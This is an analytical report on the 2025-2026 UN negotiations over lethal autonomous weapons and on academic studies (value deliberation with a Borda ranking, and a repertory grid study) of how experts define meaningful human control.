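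Turkey stated on record before the adoption that these words create no new legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law, according to the United Nations transcript of the last day. Australia and Israel had taken the same view during the week. Governments have thus agreed that people must exercise judgement and control in order to obey existing law, but not that there is a separate duty to keep a weapon under human control. If an attack by an autonomous weapon turned out to be lawful, it is hard to see how anyone could use this text to object that humans had too little control over it.

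The group was more precise about which weapons it was discussing. The chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or main function. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a class, such as any tank in a valley, falls under the definition. The text treats a "specific group of targets" differently. The chair explained that this means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation.

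Amoroso and Tamburrini drew almost the same line when they distinguished a salvo of missiles fired at chosen tanks from a Brimstone missile searching an area marked on a map. An investigator can tell which side of the line an attack falls on by finding out whether anyone had identified the formation beforehand. The two researchers used the line to decide which attacks should be permitted, but governments have used it only to decide which weapons to discuss.

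### Which criteria survived

The December 2025 draft included most of the other groups' criteria in some form. Among these were a responsible chain of command, from the officers, and limits on area and time, from the NGO Article 36. The draft also called for training and understandable interfaces, which might have helped the crew of the Patriot battery in Iraq, and for measures against bias in data sets, a concern of Human Rights Watch. One provision, similar to the first of the ICRC's two proposed bans, prohibited the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires.

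The adopted report was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced it on 5 September (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026), so the first accounts came from people who had followed the talks. Human Rights Watch wrote that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. It said the text had lost references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and that the group had narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law alone.

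Statements by governments and other observers make it possible to check most of this list, and they add some items to it:

| Provision | Who had argued for something similar | December 2025 draft | Outcome in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons | Roff and Moyes, Human Rights Watch | Missing | Present in the July draft, then removed |
| Regard for ethical considerations | NGOs | Included | Removed |
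| Applying the rules during design and development | Trabucco | Included | Removed |
| No major change of mission parameters by the weapon itself | Stop Killer Robots | Included | Left for future talks, according to France |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Military lawyers, ICRC | Included | Left for future talks, according to France and the United States |
| Limits on the number of engagements | Article 36 | Included | Deleted from the chair's text during the final week |
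| Compliance with all applicable international law | Human Rights Watch | Included | Narrowed to law applicable in armed conflict |

Human Rights Watch seems to be right that ethics was left out, since Panama regretted the same omission at the September preparatory meeting. Panama also regretted the absence of some practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. Austria, which worded its criticism more carefully than the campaigners, said that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

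The requirement of predictability was already absent from the December 2025 draft. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, covered the January consultation at which observers raised their remaining concerns about that draft. The requirement was back by July, when the ICRC, in a paper commenting on that month's version, asked states to preserve it. In November, HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a repost of an article from the German site heise online, again listed predictability, reliability and traceability as missing from the agreed elements. The requirement was probably less settled than the campaigners' account suggests.

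Human Rights Watch probably overstates what was lost in the scope of the law. The chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", follows a United States proposal and is broader than humanitarian law. The Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, an observer, pointed out that it also covers arms control treaties. Norway thought it would include human rights law to the extent that this applies in war. The phrase does leave out policing, which is Amnesty International's concern.

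Removing predictability from the text is more serious than removing a general reference to ethics, because an inspector can test whether a weapon behaves the same way in a hundred trials, while "due regard" for ethics is compatible with almost any decision. The ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects still depends on what commanders can anticipate. The ICRC had wanted to keep the technical requirements as well, because it thought the two provisions together put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. The December draft called for "realistic" simulations, and when that word was dropped, Australia asked the group to restore it, as a further United Nations transcript shows.

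### A duty or a menu?

Three days before the adoption, Human Rights Watch asked states to keep four measures: a responsible chain of command, limits on the operation, a rule that only a human may change the weapon's mission, and a way to deactivate the weapon (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). Much of the final week's debate was about whether such measures would be compulsory.

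Israel, Canada and Australia saw the draft's measures as tools that a state could choose from according to the circumstances. The ICRC replied that the measures were already a bare minimum. They included limits on area and time, for example, but the draft set no maximum for either. Norway praised the chair for an opening sentence that made the list neither mandatory nor optional. That wording was good diplomacy, but an investigator could not enforce it.

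The American position was stricter in places than its critics suggest. The United States held that three measures are always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. It objected to a sentence saying that people "can" limit a weapon's effects, because the law requires them to do so where necessary. However, it wanted to qualify the power to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack with the words "to the extent feasible". An army that buys a weapon without a radio link could then argue that recalling it was never feasible. To prevent this, reviewers would have to ask whether a link was feasible both when the army bought the weapon and on the day of the attack.

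Belgium pointed out that the draft allowed a major change to a weapon's mission if "a human" authorised it, and that this human could be an employee of the manufacturer. It wanted the rule to specify a person operating the system. Israel thought the whole condition was misguided because, in its view, a weapon could lawfully adjust itself within limits set in advance. The United States also had practical and legal objections. France later listed the subject among those missing from the report. The omission matters a great deal for weapons that learn in the field, because the December draft would have barred a weapon from making a major change to its own mission through real-time learning without human intervention.

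### Reasons for and against new rules

Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons, and that it had heard no convincing argument for adding restrictions in advance. It also sees advantages in the weapons and expects that they could reduce the harm the law of war exists to limit.

The Lieber Institute commentary identifies three recurring American arguments: existing law already demands human judgement where it matters most; fixed standards could put an army at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them; and people remain accountable whatever the machine does, so a new definition of control is unnecessary. At the preparatory meeting, the United States also said that governments need more time for detailed legal and technical work, perhaps in specialised subgroups, and should exchange information about their practice. India also wanted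 more time, and warned against stigmatising new technology or obstructing its peaceful uses.

Supporters of a treaty answer that general rules leave too much for each army to decide. Austria fears that a "myriad" of national interpretations could undermine international law, and thinks technology is moving too fast for another round of discussion. Sri Lanka said that existing law was not designed for algorithmic warfare, and that armed forces could invoke the "operational context" whenever they wanted to lower the standard. South Africa argued that after more than ten years of talks, a clear mandate to negotiate was the only justifiable next step, though it wanted to keep the talks within the CCW because splitting them across several forums could deepen divisions.

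As the ICRC pointed out, the draft set no fixed numbers. The American objection to a single standard would be convincing against such numbers, but it has much less force against this text. The worry that enemies will ignore the rules is harder to dismiss, because an outsider can't easily see whether a drone waited for human approval, and the December draft left investigations to each state. But that worry is also a reason to bind rivals, which only a treaty could do.

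Austria is right that national interpretations differ, as the American, British and Dutch wordings show. Whether a treaty would change this depends on its content. If governments made the September elements binding without restoring any of the checkable requirements, the United States and Austria could both ratify the treaty and keep interpreting "control" as they do now. Austria's claim about urgency is plausible but hard to measure. Armies are adding autonomous functions to their weapons, but News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

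### The October vote and the November compromise

Support for negotiations grew quickly in the last year of the group's mandate. In September 2025, 42 states jointly said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). By September 2026 the number had risen to 76, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW. The CCW's consensus rule prevents a majority from adopting anything on its own.

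Support looks larger still in the General Assembly, which votes by majority. In 2025 a resolution on autonomous weapons received 156 votes in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In the version it then adopted, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the full Assembly asked the CCW to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states voted in the committee for a new resolution, which the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument, according to A News.

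These votes show which way most governments lean, but they are not binding. At least 35 of the 163 states were not parties to the CCW, which has only 128 parties. The heise headline that 163 states "want a ban" overstates the result, because a state can vote for negotiations and still want a treaty with few prohibitions.

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday, 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The expert group now has two years to write an instrument and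 recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, which governments will then decide.

Both sides gave something up. The supporters lost the verb they wanted and the guarantee of a treaty. The United States had asked for five years, according to the heise article, and got two. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Germany, which is willing to negotiate a binding protocol, had told heise that it did not rule out supporting a different mandate if that could win consensus. Given such positions, the most likely result in 2028 may be a text that some governments treat as a step towards law and others treat as final.

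### Who may contribute

Governments also decide who else may speak. Observers such as the ICRC, NGOs and universities can speak in the expert group and propose wording, but they can't block a text. In September 2026 the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, speaking also for Utrecht University, suggested assigning the duty to anticipate a weapon's effects to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This phrase from Additional Protocol I would have made it clearer whose judgement counts. Observers are at a greater disadvantage when states negotiate informally. The chair's online consultation in January was for observers only, so they could give their views but couldn't answer a government's objections directly.

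Before the Review Conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with two other organisations, urged states to let civil society participate meaningfully. Some reports claim that Russia contested observers' participation in November. There is firmer evidence of broader obstruction. According to the heise article, Russia used the consensus rule to nearly halt the conference's regular work, including its review of how states apply the existing protocols. Nakamitsu also regretted that procedural disagreements had prevented this review, but she did not name a country. If any state can stop a conference this way, observers' access depends on the goodwill of the governments they criticise.

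The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain lets outsiders write recommendations together instead of commenting on a text that states control. The Dutch government launched it in 2023, and its members include former diplomats, military experts and academics. No member can veto a report on behalf of a government, but for the same reason no government has to follow one, and a sponsor can adopt the parts it likes. The commission is therefore better suited to working out criteria than to deciding who must follow them.

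One developer, the American AI company Anthropic, has also tried to set a limit by contract. It sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", according to the Lieber Institute commentary, and later designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, claiming that the government was retaliating against it for its speech. A contract does not need the consent of 128 states, but it binds only the parties who sign it, and an army can look for another supplier. The Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI that refers to existing policy requirements for human control, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

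## How can researchers draw shared values from a mixed group?

Diplomats in Geneva can agree on words such as "control" and "judgement" without finding out what each delegation wants to protect with them. Two teams of academics have tried to find this out from small, mixed groups. Ilse Verdiesen, who did the research while working for the Dutch army, and Virginia Dignum, who leads a responsible AI research group in Sweden, used value deliberation. In this structured discussion, participants rank options, discuss the values at stake and rank the options again. Jurriaan van Diggelen and two colleagues used the repertory grid, an interview method in which researchers ask a person how two of three examples differ from the third to find the distinctions that person uses. Both methods produce answers that researchers can count, whereas the SIPRI and ICRC consultation relied on its researchers to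 summarise what experts had said.

### Eight steps and two rankings

Pigmans, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, developed value deliberation and tried it at a citizens' summit in Rotterdam in 2017. The inspiration was the Delphi method, in which anonymous experts answer several rounds of questions until they reach a consensus. Pigmans let participants talk to each other directly, and wanted them to understand each other's positions whether or not they agreed. Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes eight steps:

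1. The participants formulate the options.
2. They list arguments for and against each option.
3. They rank the options from most to least acceptable.
4. Each participant notes which values are relevant to each option, and whether the option promotes or threatens them.
5. The group discusses these values.
6. Everyone ranks the options again.
7. The group compares and discusses the rankings.
8. The participants evaluate the process and how it affected them.

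The core of the method is to discuss values before returning to the options. An officer may want a drone to fire at once, while a campaigner may want it never to fire by itself, and if they debate only those two options, they can end up repeating the same arguments. If they discuss values first, they may find that the officer is worried about the soldiers on the road and the campaigner about the villagers beside it. Both might call this safety, and they could then discuss whose safety each option protects.

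The pandemic prevented an in-person meeting, so the participants did the first three steps in a questionnaire sent three days before an online session. Steps 1 and 7 lost some of their purpose. The researchers had already written the options, so participants couldn't add any in step 1. The researchers calculated the group's rankings only after the session, so participants couldn't see in step 7 whether the group's order had changed.

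### A road, a rock and six options

In the scenario, soldiers are clearing a road of improvised bombs. An autonomous drone protects them from above, with air-to-ground missiles and software that recognises faces, weapons and explosives. It detects movement behind a large rock near a narrow part of the road, 300 metres from the soldiers. The participants had to rank these options:

| Option | What the drone identifies | What it does next |
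|---|---|---|
| A | Weapons aimed at the soldiers | Warns the soldiers and takes no further action |
| B | Weapons aimed at the soldiers | Asks permission to attack |
| C | Weapons aimed at the soldiers | Attacks automatically |
| D | Three people aiming weapons, whose faces it matches to members of an opposing group with 99% confidence | Attacks automatically |
| E | The same as in D | Shares the identification with the commander and asks permission to attack |
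| F | (None of the options is acceptable) | |

The options differ in whether a person decides on the attack (B and E) or the drone attacks by itself (C and D), and in whether the drone has identified the people behind the rock. A participant who ranks B above C therefore wants a person to decide, and one who ranks D above C considers the identification an improvement. But the identification combines a face match, group membership and a percentage, so the ranking can't show which of these mattered to the participant.

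Verdiesen wrote the options from personal military and technical knowledge, discussed them with a second researcher and tested them in a pilot. As the dissertation describes them, the options seem reasonable, but they omit an arrangement that armies already use in air defence, in which the machine attacks unless a supervisor stops it. If the panel had been able to add an option, an officer might have proposed giving the commander ten seconds to object, or a campaigner might have proposed that the soldiers withdraw. The study can therefore show which of Verdiesen's options the panel preferred, but not which solution the panel would have proposed itself.

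### How the Borda count works

The researchers combined the individual rankings into a single order using a Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in each person's list. In this version, an option gets one point for each first place, two for each second place and so on, and the option with the lowest total is the most acceptable to the group.

Here is an invented example with three people and three of the options:

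| | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A, C, D | A, C, D |
| Person 2 | A, C, D | A, D, C |
| Person 3 | A, D, C | A, D, C |
| Total for A | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Total for C | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 |
| Total for D | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |

The group's order changes from A, C, D to A, D, C, although only the second person has changed their mind. One person can reverse the order of two options when they are nearly tied.

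The count uses the whole of each list, so a candidate that everyone places second can beat one that half the group loves and the other half hates. This helps a group find something everybody can live with, but it can also hide a minority's strong objection. For example, anyone who ranks option F above C and D presumably finds both automatic attacks unacceptable. Suppose five people in a group of twelve did this, with F in fourth place, and the other seven put F last. F would score 62 points (five times four, plus seven times six). C and D would share the remaining 118 points from the bottom three places, or about 59 each. F would still finish last, so the final order would not show that nearly half the group had rejected automatic attack.

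### Who took part

Verdiesen and Dignum invited 33 experts on autonomous weapons and related subjects. Fourteen took part, six in one session and eight in another. The results come from 12 of them because two sets of answers were unusable. One participant had not filled in the first questionnaire before the session, and another finished the second ranking before the discussion.

The published percentages imply that the 12 participants were four researchers (33 per cent), three staff from the Dutch Ministry of Defence (25 per cent), two policymakers (17 per cent), two people from industry (17 per cent) and one NGO representative (8 per cent). Only about a fifth were military personnel. About a third had worked with drones, and the same share had been in a war or conflict zone.

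One reason Verdiesen gives for choosing this method is that it meets five conditions for legitimate deliberation set out by the political scientist James Fishkin. One of them is diversity, which means that the group considers all the major positions the public holds. The method makes this possible, but whether it happens depends on who is invited. A single NGO representative can explain the case for a ban to the others, but if that person is ill or is a moderate, the case may hardly come up. Even if the representative does make the case, their list is only one of twelve in the Borda count.

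Verdiesen defends the small number of participants by arguing that a narrow question and well-informed participants make each conversation more valuable. This is a fair defence of a study of how experts reason, but a weaker one of a group ranking, because a dozen well-informed people can still be unrepresentative.

### What the panel preferred

Before the discussion, the group's order from most to least acceptable was A, B, E, C, D, F. Afterwards, the order was the same except that C and D, the two automatic attacks, had swapped places.

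The stable part of the ranking is more informative. In both rounds, the panel ranked every option in which the drone waits for a person above every option in which it attacks by itself. The panel put option A, the plain warning, first, although it gives the soldiers the least help against an ambush. Participants had listed a late response to the threat among the options' disadvantages, so they knew the risk of caution. This ranking fits the default in Amoroso and Tamburrini's model, which leaves the decision to a person.

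The panel also preferred B to E in both rounds, although the commander decides in both options and E's facial recognition would give the commander more information about who the people behind the rock are. One participant felt very uncomfortable with the recognition software and raised privacy concerns. Others may have feared that a commander who sees "99 per cent" will approve the attack without thinking, since participants listed automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily, as a disadvantage.

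The participants marked eight values from a list of sixteen as relevant: safety, meaningful human control, proportionality, accountability, responsibility, predictability, reliability and explainability. The other eight were fairness, suffering, harm, human dignity, privacy, trust, robustness and blame.

This list is awkward to use for defining meaningful human control because "meaningful human control" is on it, and a definition can't contain the term it is meant to define. Its inclusion does show that the panel considers such control relevant. Another problem is that the eight don't include human dignity, which is central to the campaigners' case, even though participants named the dehumanisation of the target as a disadvantage. The panel had one NGO representative, and a panel with six campaigners might well have chosen dignity, so we can infer little from its absence about how much it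 matters to the wider debate.

When asked what was missing, the participants named distinction, necessity and precaution, legal principles that any military lawyer would expect alongside proportionality. They also named accuracy, human autonomy, security, usability, the skills of the people involved, the relationship between humans and robots, and the mental and emotional health of the troops. Troops' health rarely comes up in the diplomatic talks, which is a good reason to ask soldiers.

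### Why "99 per cent" reassured some and worried others

Participants in the discussion disagreed about the percentage in options D and E. Military participants without expertise in computer vision thought that a confidence of 99 per cent made the drone more reliable. An expert in computer vision thought the figure was too uncertain, and did not consider the identification an improvement, because it made the system harder to understand.

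Both reactions make sense. Soldiers rarely know anything about an enemy position with 99 per cent certainty. They also judged the scenario by their rules of engagement, which depend on whether somebody shows hostile intent. Three people hiding near a road and aiming weapons at soldiers already seem to show it, so a match with known members of an armed group looks like a second, independent reason to fire.

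Someone who builds such software will first ask what the 99 per cent refers to. For example, if the software wrongly matches one innocent face in a hundred, and the drone scans 1,000 villagers and five members of the armed group on its patrol, it will flag about ten villagers. Even if it also recognises all five members, about two thirds of the people it identifies will be villagers. A confidence score is also only the software's estimate, and it can be much too high when the light, the angle or the faces differ from those in the training data. If the software is right about each face 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will be right about all three people behind the rock only 97 per cent of the time.

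A soldier and an engineer could therefore both tick "reliability" on the list of values and draw opposite conclusions. The soldier would put D above C because the drone has checked more. The engineer might put C above D because the additional check gives people unwarranted confidence. A researcher who counted only the ticks would see agreement. In this case the discussion brought out the difference, which is an advantage over a questionnaire that people fill in alone.

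### What can a small swap show?

Verdiesen concludes that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options. At the end of the sessions, some participants said they had deliberately changed their ranking, but most said they had not, or had not meant to. One said the discussion had changed how she read the options. Verdiesen infers from the difference between the two group rankings that some participants changed their ranking unconsciously.

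The discussion may have had this effect, but the study can't rule out other explanations. People who rank six similar options twice, some days apart, will often produce slightly different lists. C and D were ranked next to each other, where small inconsistencies are most likely to show, and a single participant may be enough to reverse a close result, as the invented example illustrates. The participants had also filled in a second questionnaire about values before they spoke to each other, and reading that list could have affected them more than the conversation did.

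In the questionnaire published with the study, the ranking question lists the options in the order A, B, E, D, C, F, which is exactly the order of the group's second result. If the participants' screens showed the same list, anyone who left it untouched would have reproduced that result. The first questionnaire used the same order, so this can't by itself explain the change between the rounds. But participants who had already ranked the options once, and had just spent a session discussing them, may have been more inclined to leave the list unchanged the second time.

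A comparison group would settle much of this. The researchers could divide the participants at random, have half discuss values and the other half do an unrelated task of the same length, then ask everyone to rank again. If C and D swapped places in both halves, the discussion would not be the cause. Splitting the 14 volunteers would have left only seven in each half, so the researchers would have needed more participants, and Verdiesen says the field has few experts to invite.

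After the sessions, the researchers asked four other experts to review the results. Two replied, and both said they could use the results in their work. This suggests the method may be useful, but experts can find a result useful whether or not the discussion caused it. The study supports the modest conclusion that a mixed panel can go through the process in an online session, and that this panel preferred human decisions both before and after it.

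### Where the list of values came from

Since the participants chose from a list, it matters who had a say in making it. Verdiesen took most of it from earlier research and added values that participants in a pilot had missed. The earlier research began with a master's thesis, Verdiesen (2017), in *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, which combined a literature review, a short online survey with 57 complete responses and interviews with six experts:

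- Toby Walsh, a researcher in artificial intelligence
- Peter Asaro, an academic who was also part of the campaign to ban killer robots
- Miriam Struyk of the Dutch peace organisation PAX
- Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania
- two Dutch officers, one from army headquarters and one from the headquarters of the defence ministry

Each interviewee chose three photographs of autonomous weapons and explained which value each represented. Two of them chose the Sea Hunter, an American ship designed to sail for months without a crew. One talked about the distance such machines put between people and the battlefield, the other about the speed of the arms race. Verdiesen and a second researcher then coded the interviews separately and kept the 22 items that both had found. These items differ widely in kind. "Human dignity" is a value. "Intervene at all times" and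 "recall them" are closer to norms, because they state what people must be able to do, while "inevitability" describes an attitude that one interviewee disliked. Sorting the items into values, norms and criteria would have made the later list easier to use.

Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum (2019), in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, used the same literature, survey and interviews to select nine items for an experiment. Each respondent read one version of a story in which a drone protecting a convoy near Mosul attacks an approaching car and kills its four passengers and five children playing nearby. In one version a person operates the drone, and in the other two it is autonomous. Respondents then rated statements from 0 to 100.

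In a study by Verdiesen and colleagues, 239 people working for the Dutch defence ministry (149 military and 90 civilian) rated the statement that a drone's actions respected human dignity. The average score was 36 when a person operated the drone, and 28 and 24 for the two autonomous versions, although the same people died in each case. Among 294 civilians recruited online, the scores hardly differed (29, 31 and 31). The researchers caution against comparing the two samples directly, because neither is representative. Still, the result makes it harder to dismiss dignity as a concern of campaigners alone, since it was the defence staff who saw a difference. The researchers also concede that anxiety, one of their nine items, is an emotion rather than a moral value, and that their samples give a Western view.

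No one from the ICRC or UNIDIR was among the six interviewees, and neither body appears in the description of the later panel. The researchers read UNIDIR's papers and reports by Human Rights Watch, so those arguments have some influence on the list, but reading a report gives its writers no chance to object when a researcher leaves out distinction or precaution. For the dissertation, Verdiesen also spoke to a Delft professor, an aerospace researcher and two operators from the Dutch air force's drone squadron. Those conversations covered the academic framework and how crews plan and evaluate drone missions, and were not a source of values.

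The underlying approach, value-sensitive design, tells researchers to identify both the people who will use a technology and the people whose lives it will affect. Verdiesen concentrated on the obvious groups, namely the military, policymakers, industry and NGOs, without a full analysis, and left out the people who live beside the road in the scenario. Boshuijzen-van Burken, who has reviewed the use of value-sensitive design for autonomous military systems and discusses Verdiesen's studies, refers to the Martens Clause in arguing for including the values of society at large. Under this provision of humanitarian law, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no treaty covers a case, and nobody can establish what the public conscience dictates by asking only experts.

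### Twelve experts and eight machines

Boshuijzen-van Burken later worked with van Diggelen and Vince on the repertory grid study, published in 2025. They were concerned instead that experts from different fields may misunderstand each other about human control because they use different concepts, and that a list of values written in advance would hide these differences. The repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly introduced in 1955 for research on personality, lets each person supply the concepts.

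The researchers interviewed twelve experts for about two hours each between March and May 2024. Four worked in human factors (the study of how people interact with machines), four in engineering and artificial intelligence, three in philosophy and one in the military. All came from Australia or the Netherlands and had more than ten years of experience. They discussed eight examples:

- a person driving a car
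- the Reaper, a remotely piloted drone with a crew of two
- a munition that circles for up to two hours and attacks a radar whose signature a person entered before launch
- a hypothetical mini drone that searches for a particular face and kills the person
- a robot that obeys written instructions through a large language model
- a robot that works as a member of the team, illustrated with a scene from a *Terminator* film
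- a computer virus that spreads widely but activates only in a certain type of nuclear centrifuge
- a program that spreads false stories on social media and learns to persuade people

The interviewer began with a practice example about animals. Given a cat, a dog and an elephant, a participant might say that the cat and the dog are alike because they are suitable as pets, while the elephant is not. This produces a distinction with two poles, "suitable as a pet" and "not suitable as a pet".

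Applied to weapons, the same question raises issues close to those disputed in Geneva. An expert comparing the Reaper, the anti-radar munition and the mini drone might say that the munition and the mini drone are alike because people control them only before launch, whereas the Reaper's crew controls it throughout the flight. The expert then rates all eight examples on a scale from 1 ("continuous control") to 5 ("control beforehand"). The car and the Reaper might get a 1, the munition and the mini drone a 5, and the robot teammate a 2 or 3. One of the twelve participants made a distinction of this kind.

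Another expert could instead group the Reaper with the mini drone because both can attack people, whereas the munition attacks radars. Both groupings are accurate, but the first reflects what matters most to people who study the targeting process, and the second the difference on which campaigners base their proposed ban. The interviewer keeps presenting new groups of three until the participant runs out of distinctions.

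### How much did the experts have in common?

The twelve interviews produced 156 distinctions. Each participant rated all eight examples on every distinction they named, so the researchers had 1,248 ratings to analyse.

Many distinctions had different names but similar meanings. Over several rounds, one researcher proposed a grouping and another refined it, until they agreed on 17 shared categories that contained 111 of the 156 distinctions. Another 26, such as whether the army has an established doctrine for using the system, came from only one participant. The researchers set aside the remaining 19 because their meaning was unclear. The most frequently mentioned categories were autonomy, destructiveness, the timing of control and embodiment (whether a system has a physical body or exists only as software).

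The choice of examples probably influenced that result. Two of the eight were computer programs without a body, so it is not surprising that embodiment came up often. If all eight had been missiles and drones, embodiment might not have come up at all, and the experts might have talked more about search areas or flight times. Only the anti-radar munition and the mini drone are clearly the kind of autonomous weapon that the Geneva talks are mainly about.

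To measure how much the experts' vocabularies overlapped, the researchers used an average pairwise Jaccard index. For two people, the Jaccard index is the number of items they share divided by the number of different items that either of them used:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It is 0 if they share nothing and 1 if their lists are identical. The researchers calculated it for every pair of participants and took the average. An invented example with three people shows how this works:

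- Anna uses timing, autonomy and trust.
- Ben uses timing, autonomy and training.
- Carla uses timing and destructiveness.

Anna and Ben have four different items between them and share two, so their index is 0.5. Anna and Carla share one out of four, as do Ben and Carla, so each of these pairs has an index of 0.25. The average index for the three pairs is about 0.33.

The average overlap score across the 66 possible pairs of the twelve participants was 0.1755. Two people with ten distinctions each would score about the same if they had three in common (3 divided by 17, or about 0.176). No category appeared in all twelve interviews.

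That sounds low, and the researchers take it as a sign that the field lacks a common vocabulary. But they acknowledge that no other repertory grid study seems to have used this measure, so nobody knows what value is normal. Even twelve experts on bridges might not score much higher. The number also depends on how broadly the researchers defined their categories. If they had merged "timing of control" with "autonomy", for example, some pairs would have had more in common without anybody changing their mind.

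A low score is also weak evidence of disagreement. The interviewer asked participants for differences that came to mind, not whether they accepted the distinctions others had named. An engineer who never mentioned destructiveness may have thought it too obvious to say. The researchers could have checked by showing each participant the final 17 categories and asking which ones mattered for human control. They do suggest further rounds that start from this vocabulary.

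### Words that people use differently

A second measure comes closer to measuring disagreement. For each shared category, the researchers calculated the standard deviation, or spread, of the ratings for each example, then averaged these over the eight examples. If everyone who talked about the timing of control gave the Reaper a 1 and the mini drone a 5, the spread would be zero. If some gave the Reaper a 1 and others a 5, the spread would be large, and they would be using the same word for different things or seeing the same machine very differently.

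The spread was greatest for team membership, trust, moral sensitivity and training. For example, one expert might say that using a robot controlled by written instructions takes little training because anyone can type a sentence, while another might say that it takes a great deal because only an experienced user can foresee how the robot will act on that sentence. Trust is even more ambiguous because it can mean how much people trust a system or how much they should.

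The researchers added one distinction of their own to every grid by asking participants to rate how morally permissible each example was. The experts rated the program that spreads false stories least permissible, followed by the mini drone that hunts for a face, but their answers varied widely. Some considered the mini drone highly immoral because facial recognition is unreliable. Others saw no fundamental difference between it and the munition that attacks radars, a view that would surprise the campaigners and the ICRC. Participants also said they often needed to know more, such as how the developers had tested the software and exactly where an army would use it.

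The experts agreed more about the machines than about the terms. The researchers summarised all the ratings in a two-dimensional map, which captured 70 per cent of the variation and placed similar examples near each other. The anti-radar munition was close to the mini drone, and the robot with a language model was close to the robot teammate. The two computer programs were also near each other, but not as close. So experts who disagree about what "autonomy" means may still sort systems in much the same way, which is a point in favour of UNIDIR's scenarios.

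The choice of interviewees limits all of these findings. One military expert is too few to distinguish a military way of thinking from one person's habits. Three philosophers are also too few to show what philosophers think, because people in the same field can differ as much as people in different ones. The list of fields includes no lawyers or NGO staff, the two groups that have done most to shape the debate about human control. Lawyers might have introduced shared terms, such as distinction and proportionality, or added another ten distinctions that nobody else used. All three researchers work in or near defence research, and they chose the examples partly from their experience in NATO working groups.

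### Changes in preference and differences in concepts

The value deliberation measures what people prefer and whether discussion changes their preferences, while the repertory grid measures which concepts people use and how differently they apply them. A group could agree on one measure and disagree on the other. Everyone on Verdiesen and Dignum's panel could rank the warning first, some because they distrust the drone's software and others because the rules of engagement require a warning. Two experts could also use the same concepts but rank the options in opposite orders, because one cares more about the soldiers and the other about the villagers.

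Trust shows why it helps to have both studies. It was not among the eight values that Verdiesen's participants marked beforehand, but the panel went on to discuss it at length, and Verdiesen calls trust in the drone's decisions crucial. In van Diggelen's study, trust was one of the words that experts applied most differently. So if a panel agrees that soldiers must be able to trust a weapon, its members may have agreed on very little. One may mean that the weapon should rarely make mistakes, and another that its crew should know when to expect them. Engineers would design different tests for these two demands.

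A researcher could therefore use grids first, to discover which words cause trouble, and then hold a deliberation in which the facilitator makes sure that people explain those words. Twelve two-hour interviews would take 24 hours, and the researcher would still have to group the distinctions, which van Diggelen and colleagues say existing software does not support. Participants also find the interviews demanding. For these reasons, the grid is suitable for a dozen people but hardly for the delegations of 128 states.

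Value deliberation is easier to repeat. In an earlier account, Verdiesen and Dignum propose holding online sessions before meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts, so that delegates hear views from outside their own governments. They do not expect the sessions to reconcile supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, whose positions they consider too far apart. Delegates could still learn something if the organisers invited several lawyers and campaigners, as well as people from countries where armies use drones, and published how many participants had ranked "none of the options is acceptable" above an automatic attack.

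## How does an agreed value become a criterion that can be checked?

Engineers and inspectors need more specific requirements than a list of values. Experts may agree that safety and predictability matter, but someone still has to decide what a particular drone must do and how to check whether it does. Much of the research on this step comes from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. It began with a philosophical account of control, which later researchers tried to turn into something an organisation can use.

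### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, drawing on older debates about free will and moral responsibility. As Verdiesen reports them, the "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The "tracing" condition requires its actions to be traceable to at least one person with a proper technical and moral understanding of the system. According to Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, this person must also be able to act, and must know that others may hold them responsible.

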